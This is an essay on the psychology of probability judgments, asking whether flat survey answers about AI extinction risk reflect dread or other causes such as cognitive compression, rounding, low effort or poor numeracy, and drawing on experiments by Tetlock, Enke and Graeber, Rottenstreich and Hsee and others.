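Even people who notice the deadline often underestimate how fast a risk accumulates. Suppose a house has a 1% chance of flooding each year. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one flood is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. Adding up the yearly risks gives 30%, which is close, but averaging them gives 1%, the same as for a single year. Someone who averages will therefore give the same answer for any time horizon, even if floods don't frighten her.

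Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues consider averaging as one of the shortcuts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They describe the underestimation of accumulating risk as well replicated and suggest another reason for it. When researchers ask for a probability, people may instead judge a tendency, such as how aggressive a government is, because that is more natural. A government that seems aggressive today will seem so tomorrow. People then turn the tendency into a probability for the first period, and that number anchors their answers for later ones. "AI is dangerous" is a judgement of this kind, with no time period attached.

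Tetlock and colleagues analysed forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The forecasters, some of them specialists, judged whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged whether particular borders would change or regions would secede within the same periods, and whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years.

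The last question is the most frightening, and a change in somebody else's border is among the least. The group's average answers, with specialists and others combined, were about these:

| Event | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given country declares that it has nuclear weapons | 6% | 10% | 17% |
| A given border changes or a region secedes | 7% | 11% | 20% |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon in combat | Not asked | 10% | 16% |

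The three averages are nearly the same at 10 years, which makes them easy to compare. The answers about nuclear war rose slightly less than the others, as they would if dread made answers flatter. But the difference is only a few percentage points and comes from 34 people's answers to a single question. Most of the apparently weak response to time also appears in the answers about borders.

None of these averages is flat. Across the first two subjects, forecasts rose by an average of 4 percentage points between 5 and 10 years, and by 8 more between 10 and 25. Tetlock and colleagues compared each person's later answers with what her first answer would imply if the risk stayed constant. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave lower answers for the longer periods than a constant risk would imply. Specialists in nuclear proliferation came closest to the constant-risk figures,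 at least when they forecast proliferation. These figures would be a poor standard if the real risk of border changes had risen and fallen over time, but the researchers reject this objection for 1997 to 2022.

The specialists were also more consistent about nuclear war. Their average was 5% for 10 years and 40% for 100, almost exactly what a constant risk would give. The other forecasters averaged 13% and 42%, but a constant risk would have given about 75% for 100 years. This comparison is rough, because compounding each person's answer and then averaging gives a lower figure than compounding the average. Still, it suggests that knowledge of the subject makes answers rise more with the time horizon, even for nuclear war.

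These forecasters had more help than most survey respondents, because they gave answers for all the periods and the instructions told them that the cumulative risk could never fall. But the instructions also made some answers look flatter, because forecasters could answer only in tenths and had to write 0 for anything below 5%. A forecaster whose estimate rose from 0.5% to 4% would have written 0 both times and looked completely insensitive to the time horizon. Zeros made up 65% of all answers.

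### Pulled towards the middle

Weighing arguments and averaging risks are mistakes about time, but another explanation, compression, covers severity as well. On this view, a person who is unsure of her estimate mixes it with a default, the number she would give before thinking about the particular question. The less sure she is, the more weight she gives the default.

The mixing is easiest to describe in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that. A 50% chance has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. If *w* is the weight she gives her own belief, then:

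log-odds of answer = *w* × log-odds of belief + (1 − *w*) × log-odds of default

Suppose she gives equal weight to her belief and a default of 50%. The default's log-odds are 0, so her answer has half the log-odds of her belief, and its odds are the square root of her belief's odds. A belief of 1% has odds of 1 to 99, whose square root is about 0.10, so she answers 9%. A belief of 4% has odds of 1 to 24, whose square root is about 0.20, so she answers 17%. She thinks the second event is four times as likely as the first, but her answer for it is less than twice as high.

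Other weights and defaults give these answers:

| Weight on belief | Default | Answer when belief is 1% | Answer when belief is 4% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 1% | 4% | 4 |
| Half | 50% | 9.1% | 17% | 1.9 |
| A quarter | 50% | 24% | 31% | 1.3 |
| Half | 5% | 2.3% | 4.5% | 2.0 |
| A quarter | 5% | 3.4% | 4.7% | 1.4 |

The weight mainly determines how flat the answers are, and the default mainly determines their level. This matters for AI because strong compression towards 50% would turn most small probabilities into answers far above 5%, so it can't easily produce answers of 5%. With equal weights and a default of 50%, a person who answers 5% must believe the chance is only about 1 in 360.

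A default near 5% fits the AI researchers' medians better. In the last row of the table, beliefs of 1% and 4% become 3.4% and 4.7%, and a person who then rounds to the nearest 5 writes 5% both times. Both steps are needed, since rounding alone would turn 1% into 0. A fourfold difference in belief can therefore disappear because the person is unsure and prefers round numbers.

Compression can also explain why two medians are close together, which a few careless respondents cannot. A few random answers hardly move a median, but if everyone is somewhat unsure, everyone's answer moves toward a default. When people share the same default and give it the same weight, the reported median is the compressed version of the median belief. Two medians can then be close together even if nobody was careless and most people noticed the difference between the questions.

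### Coloured balls and share prices

Some of the best evidence linking uncertainty to compressed answers comes from experiments that involve nothing frightening. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) showed people two bags, each with 100 red and blue balls in known proportions. A computer picked a bag, with known chances, and drew one or more balls from it. Participants then gave the probability that it had picked a particular bag. For example, if bag A had a 5% chance of being picked, and three-quarters of its balls were red compared with a quarter of bag B's, then drawing one red ball should raise the probability of bag A to about 14%.

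After each answer, Enke and Graeber asked people how certain they were that the best possible answer lay within one percentage point of their own. The researchers call any remaining doubt "cognitive uncertainty". It is doubt about whether one has handled the available information properly, as distinct from the unavoidable doubt about which bag the computer picked. People reported at least some cognitive uncertainty in 93% of cases.

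The more uncertain people were, the closer their answers tended to be to 50%, whether the right answer was high or low. Enke and Graeber estimated the default, the answer that uncertain people drift toward, at 52%. In log-odds, answers moved about 0.55 as much as the right answers did among people who reported no uncertainty, and about 0.34 as much among people who were 50% uncertain. If these figures also hold for small probabilities, the first group would report a tenfold difference as a factor of about 3.5, and the second as a factor of about 2.2.

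As they point out, averages alone couldn't show whether everyone mixes her belief with 50% or some people answer accurately while others answer at random around 50%, because both produce the same average. But the medians also moved towards 50% among the less certain half of the answers, which a small number of random answers could not have caused.

Uncertainty might accompany compression without causing it, so the researchers also made the task harder. They gave some participants the same numbers written as sums to work out. In a parallel experiment on gambles, a 10% chance became "(7×6/2 − 11)%". With the sums, uncertainty about the bags rose by 48% and the answers moved further towards the middle. The bags were no more alarming than before, so the harder question must have caused the change.

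Real forecasts showed the same tendency. One thousand people estimated the chance that $100 invested in large American companies would be worth less than a certain amount a year later. The amounts ran from $62, where the historical chance was 1%, to $134, where it was 99%. People who were more uncertain distinguished less between the amounts. The same was true of inflation forecasts and beliefs about how incomes are distributed. Worry about losing money would explain an exaggerated chance of a loss, but not why unsure people also gave too low a chance to outcomes that are almost certain.

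Compression also occurs outside probability judgments. In *Behavioral Attenuation* (2025), Enke, Graeber and colleagues report more than 30 experiments with about 8,200 people. In each, they varied one fact that should affect a decision, such as the wage for a task, the interest rate on savings or the income on which someone owes tax, and tested whether uncertain people's decisions changed less. They did in 28 of the 30 main experiments, and the link was statistically significant at the 5% level in 24. On average, people who were 50% uncertain responded about a third less than people who were sure.

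In one of these experiments, people said how much society should pay for a vaccine that would keep a given number of people from falling ill. The amounts uncertain people named depended less on that number, and this was one of the strongest results of the 30. It suggests that people may have offered about as much for a few birds in the oil ponds as for many partly because they had no idea what a bird was worth to them, and not only because each group pictured the same miserable bird.

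The experiments also give some reason to doubt that uncertainty just reflects low effort. In five of them, Enke and colleagues offered some participants ten times the reward, but this made no meaningful difference to how strongly their answers responded to changes in the question. The effect of uncertainty on this responsiveness was only a quarter as large when the researchers compared generally unsure people with generally confident ones. Much of the effect therefore depends on how hard a person finds the particular question, rather than on a general insensitivity. Someone may be confident about her taxes but very unsure when asked about human extinction.

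Enke and Graeber also find, in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, that people who are unsure how to choose between money now and money later treat different delays as partly alike. This is close to a survey respondent treating 2050 and 2100 as much the same, though choosing between payments isn't the same as estimating a risk.

### Groups that threaten nobody

Researchers have already had to reconsider one set of survey errors they once attributed to fear. Surveys in many countries have found that people greatly overestimate the size of minorities, such as immigrants, Muslims or gay people. One popular explanation was that people overestimate the size of a group when they feel threatened by it. Other researchers blamed the media, or how often people met members of the group.

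David Landy, Brian Guay and Tyler Marghetis questioned these explanations in *Bias and Ignorance in Demographic Perception* (2018). They argued that much of the error arises because people who are unsure of any proportion shift their estimate towards a more central value. This is compression in log-odds, applied to the sizes of groups instead of the probabilities of events. If people gave equal weight to the true proportion and a default of 50%, they would estimate a group that makes up 1% of the population at 9%, and a group that makes up 90% at 75%.

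In *Quirks of Cognition Explain Why We Dramatically Overestimate the Size of Minority Groups* (2025), Guay, Marghetis, Landy and Cara Wong examined about 100,000 estimates from 22 countries. People overestimated small groups and underestimated large ones. Feeling threatened by a group could explain why people overestimate its size, but not why they underestimate large groups they don't fear. They made the same kind of error about the proportion of Americans who have a passport or own a washing machine. Compression explained the estimates much better than theories about attitudes to particular groups did.

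One close parallel with AI is that someone sees a surprising number about a frightening subject and concludes that fear produced it. Asking the same respondents about a dull subject tests that conclusion. If they make the same error, fear isn't needed to explain it.

Feeling threatened could still contribute to the error. Two people may compress their estimates equally, but the one who feels threatened by immigrants may start from a higher belief and so give a higher answer. The researchers argue that attitudes add little to an error nearly everyone makes, but attitudes could still matter a great deal for a few people. The researchers could also see how far the answers were compressed because the true sizes of minority groups are known, whereas the true probability of an AI catastrophe is not.

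### How far this carries over to AI

Many forecasters in 2012 presumably wanted Assad's government to fall, and some may have feared what would follow. The affect heuristic covers hope and dislike as well as dread, so the experiment can't rule out that a constant dislike of Assad produced the constant 40%. That explanation seems strained, given how directly the balance of arguments explains the result. The experiment with bags of coloured balls can rule out an explanation based on feeling, because hardly anyone has feelings about which bag a computer picked.

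Evidence from subjects that frighten nobody isn't confounded by worry, but those subjects are far from human extinction, and some of the evidence doesn't carry over well. In the *Behavioral Attenuation* task closest to a question with different deadlines, people forecast the value of a $100 investment after various periods. The link between their uncertainty and weak responses appears to have been too small to distinguish from chance.

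Small probabilities are another difficulty. The model that Enke and Graeber use mixes probabilities directly, instead of log-odds:

answer = *w* × belief + (1 − *w*) × default

The two versions give fairly similar results between about 20% and 80%, but not near zero. Suppose a person gives nine-tenths of the weight to her belief and one-tenth to a default of 50%. If she believes the chance is 0.01%, she answers 5.0%. If she believes it is 1%, she answers 5.9%. After rounding, she writes 5% for both, although one belief is a hundred times the other. This version would explain flat answers of 5% very well, and it requires only a little uncertainty and a default that the experiments support.

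The simpler formula is probably wrong for probabilities this small. Enke and Graeber note that people usually respond more strongly near 0% and 100% than it implies, and feel surer of themselves there. In many other tasks, Enke and colleagues also found that decisions were most sensitive near "simple points", such as a wage or probability of zero, where the best choice is obvious. People's estimates of tiny proportions of white dots also kept changing with the true proportion, as the log-odds version predicts and the simpler formula does not.

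However, a question can be hard even when the answer is a number near zero. Someone offered a gamble with a 1% chance of paying out knows the chance is 1%, but when she thinks about AI and human extinction, she has to come up with the small number herself, and may have no idea whether it should be 5% or 0.005%. She may be about as uncertain as someone judging an event with a middling probability. None of the experiments here shows which version better describes her answers.

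It isn't clear what her default would be, either. Enke and Graeber say they have no general theory of where defaults come from. If AI researchers start from about 5%, they may have picked it up from earlier surveys, or it may be the figure they use for anything unlikely but serious. It may also come from a feeling. Enke and Graeber speculate that strong intuitions shape people's first reaction to a problem, and that uncertainty determines how far they move away from it. In that case, dread could be why they start from 5%, and uncertainty could be why they stay near it. A frightened person and a calm one would then start from different figures, but their answers would be equally flat.

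A survey could test this with a control question that has the same structure, such as how likely astronomers are to find another planet in the solar system, or another one bigger than Earth. Finding a planet bigger than Earth is a special case of finding any planet, just as the death of everyone is a special case of the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and both the planet and AI questions can have a deadline of 2050 or 2100. Researchers could randomly assign people to one version of each question and ask after each how sure they were of their number. If answers about planets changed as little as answers about AI, and changed least among the people who were least sure, compression would be the better explanation. If the planet answers changed a lot and the AI answers didn't, even among people who were equally unsure about both, something particular to AI would have to explain the difference,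 and dread would be an obvious candidate.

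## What does a flat answer still say about worry?

A flat answer is evidence of worry, but weak evidence if other things often flatten answers too. Experiments have found that people respond less to probability when an outcome stirs strong feelings, which supports the worry explanation. But those experiments measured choices and prices, not stated probabilities, and one found that people with strong feelings responded more to how bad the outcome was. Hurrying and poor numeracy seem to make people rely on their feelings, so finding that a respondent hurried doesn't rule out worry.

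### Seven dollars or ten

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) ran the best-known experiments on this in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. In one, people said what they would pay to avoid an imagined study in which they might get a painful but harmless electric shock. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, report that the median was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance. When the threat was a $20 penalty instead, people who faced the higher chance would pay 18 times as much as those who faced the lower one.

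Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, holds that people react strongly when something impossible becomes possible, or something likely becomes certain, and more weakly to changes in between. Rottenstreich and Hsee argued that this pattern is more pronounced for outcomes that arouse feelings. Once an electric shock is possible, people dread it, and raising its probability adds little to the dread. If dread of AI works the same way, people would respond mainly to the possibility of a catastrophe, and a deadline of 2050 may feel much like one of 2100.

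Sunstein and Zeckhauser tried something similar with law students, who said what they would pay to remove a cancer risk caused by arsenic in drinking water. Some students read only that the risk was cancer, while others read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. These were the average amounts at Harvard:

| Risk removed | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |
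| 1 in a million | $59 | $211 |

The gruesome description almost eliminated the effect of a tenfold difference in risk. But one of the groups had only 13 students, so chance could explain much of this result. Even with the plain description, students paid only four times as much to remove ten times the risk. Sunstein and Zeckhauser suggest that the word "cancer" may be frightening enough to have caused this weak response to the size of the risk. The students may also not have known what removing a one-in-a-million risk is worth.

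Another study they describe, by Sandman, Weinstein and Hallman (1998), compared nuclear waste with radon, a radioactive gas that collects in basements. Radon outrages few people because nobody put it there. People responded more strongly to a radon risk of 1 in 100,000 than to one of 1 in a million, but they responded equally to the same two risks from nuclear waste. At the same level of risk, they also felt much more threatened by the waste than by radon. This study resembles an AI survey more than the shock experiment does, because people reported how threatened they felt instead of naming a price.

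Fear may also help explain why, in the Expert Survey, the question about "human inability to control" AI got higher answers than the broader question about AI advances. Sunstein and Zeckhauser cite a 1993 study in which people would pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for insurance against all causes, which include terrorism. Someone who finds the phrase about control frightening might likewise give the narrower event a higher probability. A vivid description could have the same effect without fear, as may have happened when forecasters judged the likelihood of a Russian invasion of Poland.

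### Nobody can take 1% of a shock

In *Valuing Money and Things*, McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) explain such results without appealing to fear. A 1% chance of losing $20 is easy to evaluate because 1% of $20 is 20 cents, but there is no similar calculation for a shock. They found that people were generally less sensitive to probability when the outcome wasn't money, and argued that this is because people can't easily combine a probability with something that has no number attached. In one of their experiments, people who had first put a price on an item were as sensitive to probability as people dealing with money. The items were ordinary consumer goods, though, not outcomes that people tend to dread.

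Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, tested this rival explanation on 82 students in Basel. The experiment had three main steps:

1. Each student said how much extra she would pay for a medicine without a particular side effect, such as fever, insomnia or memory loss.
2. She chose 44 times between two medicines that each had some chance of causing a side effect, for example insomnia with a probability of 15% or fever with a probability of 10%.
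3. She made 44 matching choices between chances of losing money, where each sum was her own price for the side effect it replaced.

Half the students also saw their own prices next to the side effects. This made no detectable difference, although if McGraw and colleagues were right, it should have made choices about medicines more like choices about money. Across both groups, students chose the matching option in 55% of cases, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

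Suter and colleagues measured sensitivity to probability with a formula from prospect theory, which can be rearranged as:

odds of decision weight = δ × (odds of probability)^γ

The decision weight is how much a probability counts in someone's choice. δ raises or lowers all the weights together, and γ measures how much the weights respond to differences in probability. γ averaged 0.49 for money and 0.34 for side effects. A tenfold difference in odds therefore counted as about a threefold difference when students could lose money, and about a twofold difference when they could have side effects.

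This formula has the same form as the log-odds version of compression. When Enke and Graeber's participants were 50% uncertain about coloured balls, a tenfold difference also shrank to about a twofold one in their answers. Strong feelings and plain uncertainty can apparently make people insensitive to probability to about the same degree, so we can't tell from the size of the effect which was responsible.

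Some students seemed to ignore probabilities altogether. Under the minimax rule, people pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. This rule was not the best description of any student's choices about money. When students chose between medicines with no prices shown, it best described the choices of 31% of them, and another 40% fitted neither the minimax rule nor prospect theory.

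Suter and colleagues concede that medicines and money differ in more than the feelings they arouse, so they also compared upsetting outcomes with milder ones of the same kind. Participants were again less sensitive to probability when the outcomes were upsetting. But the upsetting losses of money were also much larger, with a median of 200 francs against 15, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feeling either.

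An earlier study from the same group, *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014), hid outcomes and probabilities behind boxes on a screen and counted how often 96 students opened them. Students looked up probabilities 5.5 times per choice about money and 4.0 times per choice about medicines. They also looked up outcomes less often for medicines, 4.5 times compared with 5.6 for money. So they paid less attention to probability when the outcomes were upsetting, but they still looked it up. Low effort would also lead people to look up less information of both kinds.

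### The kiss that didn't replicate

The evidence is weaker than it was in 2001, because a much larger study failed to reproduce one of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments. In the original, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. The kiss was preferred by 70% when they had a 1% chance of getting what they chose, and by 35% when they were certain to get it. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2*, and the figures were 47% and 51%, a small difference in the opposite direction.

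This result is evidence against the general claim that feelings make people insensitive to probability. It matters less for dread, because a kiss is pleasant. Pachur and colleagues also got mixed results with pleasant outcomes when students chose between chances of winning hotel extras such as a sauna. More students seemed to ignore probabilities than when they could win money, but the estimated γ was no lower. In FORRT's online atlas of replications, the page on *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* lists only Klein and colleagues' attempt. The shock experiment, which is more relevant to AI, may never have been repeated on that scale.

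### From prices to percentages

In all these experiments on choices and prices, researchers told people the probability and measured how they used it. Someone who would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock knows the chance is 1%, and would presumably say so if asked. She neglects the probability when deciding what to pay, but she doesn't misjudge it. Respondents in an AI survey have to estimate the probability themselves, so they have no given figure to neglect.

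The results can still support the worry explanation, but only as part of a longer argument. If dread barely grows with probability, and respondents turn their dread into a percentage, they will give about the same answer for 2050 and 2100, even though a catastrophe is more probable by the later date. The experiments support the first assumption, but they don't show that anyone turns dread into a percentage.

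They give less support to the idea that worry makes people ignore severity. The minimax rule depends only on how bad the outcomes are. Suter and colleagues also estimated that students responded more to differences between outcomes when choosing between medicines than between sums of money. Dread of that kind should lead people to give extinction a higher probability. However, memory loss and tiredness are different kinds of harm, while "a tenth" and "everyone" differ mainly in number, and the experiment with the drowning birds suggests that feelings respond poorly to numbers. Worry is therefore a more convincing explanation for answers that don't vary with the date than for answers that don't vary with the death toll.

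Colomé and colleagues measured both worry and perceived probability in the same people. They told 143 psychology students in Barcelona that breast cancer affected 4 in 100 women over 50 and that high blood pressure affected 20 in 100 women over 40. Students rated cancer as more severe (7.2 against 5.9 on an eight-point scale) and slightly more worrying. But they rated a friend or relative as less likely to have cancer (2.6) than high blood pressure (3.5).

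If the students had based those likelihood ratings on worry, they should have rated cancer higher. Worry did seem to affect their advice, since how strongly they recommended a mammogram depended more on how severe and worrying they found cancer than on how likely they thought it was. But the figures stayed on the screen while they answered, so they could base their likelihood ratings on those rather than on a feeling. Nobody can give survey respondents such figures for AI.

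The AI evidence is indirect and mixed. In YouGov's poll, the totals for concern and likelihood matched, which fits the worry explanation. Rethink Priorities' poll does not fit it, because the median estimate was high even though most respondents said they worried little. In the forecasting tournament, the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and Karger and colleagues report that these proponents also overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts. If their conviction was partly fear, that fear made their answers change more with the date rather than less.

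### Hurrying, numeracy and feelings

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested whether people rely more on feelings when they are short of time. They argue that risk and benefit tend to go together in the real world, since societies ban things that are dangerous and useless. Yet people tend to rate things they like as safe and useful, and things they dislike as neither. Someone whose ratings of risk and benefit move strongly in opposite directions may be basing both on how much she likes each thing.

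In the experiment, 54 psychology students rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, including pesticides, bicycles and nuclear power. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, with an on-screen countdown. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 with the countdown and −0.33 without it, excluding two extreme items, cigarettes and solar power, so hurried students seemed to rely more on feeling.

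The difference is small, and it fell just short of statistical significance even in a test that counted only differences in the predicted direction. The students without a clock also answered quickly, spending about 5.5 seconds on each rating, compared with 4.4 seconds for those with the clock. A comparison with people who thought for a minute might have shown a bigger effect. The students rated risk on a seven-point scale, so the experiment doesn't show that hurried people would turn a feeling into a percentage.

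In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) reproduced another experiment from the same paper, though not the time-pressure test. They gave 1,552 people information about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Reading that a technology was riskier made people think it less beneficial, and reading that it was more beneficial made them think it less risky. Reading that it had few benefits didn't change how risky they thought it was. Efendic and colleagues caution that their results don't show that feelings connect the two judgments, since people might reason from one to the other.

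Feelings may also influence less numerate people more. Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues (*Numeracy and decision making*, 2006) found that irrelevant feelings had more effect on less numerate people's decisions, and that differences in general intelligence did not explain this. Colomé and colleagues cite other research in which numerate people's emotions varied more in proportion to the probability of a loss. A numerate person's dread might therefore grow when the deadline moves from 2050 to 2100, in which case her answers wouldn't be flat even if she based them on that dread.

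So people may base their answers on worry when they make little effort or struggle with numbers. A respondent who finds percentages confusing and wants to finish the survey might write 30% for AI extinction because the thought horrifies her, then repeat it for every later question to avoid thinking again. If she had felt calm, she might have written 1% each time.

However, poor numeracy can also make people insensitive to risk, even without worry. According to slides from Decision Research, an American institute that studies judgment, less numerate people were relatively insensitive to differences in numerical levels, including for terrorism risks. Terrorism frightens people, but so does cancer, and Colomé and colleagues' students still distinguished a 4% risk from a 20% one. AI researchers are numerate, so any flatness in their answers is less likely to come from poor numeracy.

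### Comparing people who are equally careful

To separate these cases, researchers could compare worried and calm people who show equal effort and numeracy. A survey could measure worry before it mentions probabilities, give everyone a short numeracy test, and check effort with response times and reversed questions. If the worried people gave more flat answers, worry would help explain those answers beyond low effort and poor numeracy; otherwise, it would add little to the explanation.

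The comparison needs these controls because worry and numeracy are related. Ross, Stoler and Carcioppolo (2018), in *The relationship between low perceived numeracy and cancer knowledge, beliefs, and affect*, analysed answers from 3,052 American adults. Of those who were uncomfortable with medical statistics, 10.4% worried about cancer often or all the time, compared with 5.4% of the rest. Their odds of frequent worry were still about 1.7 times as high after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income and other differences. But people who found medical statistics hard to understand, or didn't use them to make decisions, were not clearly more worried after the same adjustments, so worry may be linked more to how people feel about numbers than to how well they use them.

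Suppose 60 of 100 worried people are bad with numbers, but only 20 of 100 calm people are. Suppose also that 60% of people who are bad with numbers give flat answers, as do 10% of everyone else, and that worry has no effect on these rates. Then 40 of the worried people and 20 of the calm people will give flat answers. Because flat answers are twice as common among the worried, a pollster could wrongly conclude that worry causes them.

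The bias can also be in the opposite direction. If people who worry about AI try harder because the subject matters to them, their effort could hide a real tendency for worry to flatten answers.

Someone who feels calm about AI may turn that feeling into 1% and repeat it, just as a frightened person may repeat 30%. Both would be using the affect heuristic, but a test that looks for flat answers only among worried people would miss the calm person. Researchers should therefore also check whether the *level* of flat answers follows worry more closely than the level of answers that change. If people who write 1% four times are calm and people who write 30% four times are frightened, both groups probably based their numbers on feeling. But a person who believes the risk is 30% also has good reason to be frightened, so this test alone can't show that the feeling came first.

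An experiment would be a better test. Researchers could randomly assign people to read either a frightening story about AI or a dull one with the same information, give half of each group a time limit, and then ask about different dates. If the frightening story flattened answers only among people with a time limit, that would suggest worry has this effect only when people hurry.

### How much one flat answer is worth

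A likelihood ratio measures how much a flat answer should change our minds about whether worry is at work. It is the probability of a flat answer if worry is at work, divided by the probability if it is not. We multiply the starting odds by this ratio to get the new odds.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that worry is driving an answer, and that worry flattens 80% of the answers it drives. Suppose too that other causes flatten 10% of answers whether or not worry is present. Without worry, 10% of answers are flat. With worry, 80% are flat because of it, and other causes flatten a tenth of the remaining 20%, for a total of 82%. A flat answer is therefore 8.2 times as likely with worry as without it (a likelihood ratio of 8.2), so one flat answer raises the probability of worry from 50% to 89%.

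Suppose there are four other causes, such as low effort, poor numeracy, rounding and misreading, and each independently flattens 20% of answers. About 41% of answers (0.8^4) are unaffected by all four, so together the four causes flatten 59%. When worry is also present, 92% of answers are flat. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.6, and a flat answer raises the probability of worry only to 61%.

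| Causes other than worry | Flat without worry | Flat with worry | Likelihood ratio | Probability of worry after one flat answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They flatten 10% in total | 10% | 82% | 8.2 | 89% |
| Four causes, each flattening the same 20% of answers | 20% | 84% | 4.2 | 81% |
| Four independent causes, each flattening 20% | 59% | 92% | 1.6 | 61% |
| The same four, and half of the remaining calm people believe the two probabilities are about equal | 80% | 92% | 1.2 | 54% |

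The causes are unlikely to be fully independent. People who are bad with numbers probably also hurry and round more, so the same answers may have several causes. The more the causes overlap, the closer the result gets to 81%.

The last row matters most for distant dates. In a separate survey after the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts to assume that general AI had arrived by 2070, and their median probability of extinction was 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200. If many careful people believe that two probabilities are about equal, a flat answer is almost no evidence about worry. Giving the same number for 2030 and 2100 is more informative, because few people would believe those probabilities were equal after careful thought.

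Nobody has measured these shares for questions about AI. The assumed 20% is probably too high for low effort, since typically 8–12% of people respond carelessly and some of them answer at random. In Gouret's data on mutual funds, only 11% of people gave the same probability to all four questions, whatever the reason. Equal answers would be more common with two questions than with four, and interviewers asked the four one after another, which made the differences obvious. Still, the result suggests the first row of the table isn't absurd for people who see several versions of a question.

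The conclusion also depends on how likely we thought worry was before seeing the answer. If we started at 20%, a flat answer would raise the probability to 67% with a ratio of 8.2, but only to 28% with a ratio of 1.6.

An answer that changes with severity or time horizon can be stronger evidence about worry than a flat one. In every row but the last, changing answers are only a fifth as common with worry as without it, so one changing answer lowers the probability of worry from 50% to 17%. With four independent causes, that is much stronger evidence against worry than a flat answer is for it. But the 17% depends on the assumption that worry flattens 80% of the answers it drives. If dread grows with the death toll, 80% is far too high for questions about severity, and a changing answer would be much weaker evidence against worry.

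These calculations apply to one person's pair of answers. They don't apply to the AI researchers' equal medians, which came from separate groups.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations predict flat answers in different cases, so researchers can test them against each other. Some of the predictions below are inferences that nobody seems to have tested on AI. "Calm subjects" are ones that frighten few people, such as share prices.

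| Explanation | Median or mean | One person twice, or separate groups | Response format | Numeracy | Calm subjects | Do AI data bear it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | Both stay flat if most people feel the same dread each time | Both | Level may change, but answers stay flat | Flatter among less numerate people | Answers change more | Unclear. Concern and likelihood totals match in one poll, but many forecasts change with the date |
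| Low effort | Random answers pull means together in ratio; a popular safe number can hold the median still | Mainly one person, who copies her last number | Dividing 100% makes copying harder | Somewhat flatter among less able people | As flat, or flatter if the subject is dull | Weakly. The researchers' equal medians came from separate groups |
| Poor grasp of small probabilities | Low medians stay flat; means, which depend on high answers, can change | Both | "1 in x" with examples changes the level greatly | Much flatter among less numerate people | As flat for rare events | For the level, yes. For flatness, weakly, since people still rated extinction from any cause likelier than from AI |
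| Rounding | Median sticks, then jumps; mean changes | Both | Finer answers reveal hidden differences | Flatter among less educated people, who round more | As flat | Partly. It could hide a small effect of the 100-year limit, but not a large one |
| "Fifty-fifty" | Mean rises; a low median hardly moves | Mainly one person, who repeats 50% | A visible scale reduces answers of 50% | More common among less numerate people | As common | Not for medians of 5%. It may have raised some means |
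| Misread wording | Both stay flat if most people miss the words that differ | Mainly separate groups, who see no other version | Clearer wording helps more than a new scale | Little effect | As flat | Partly. The 100-year limit lowered some high answers, so some people noticed it |
| Compression | Both move towards the default | Both | Harder questions give flatter answers | Flatter among people who are unsure, numerate or not | As flat if people are equally unsure | Untested. It fits medians of 5% if people's default is near 5% |
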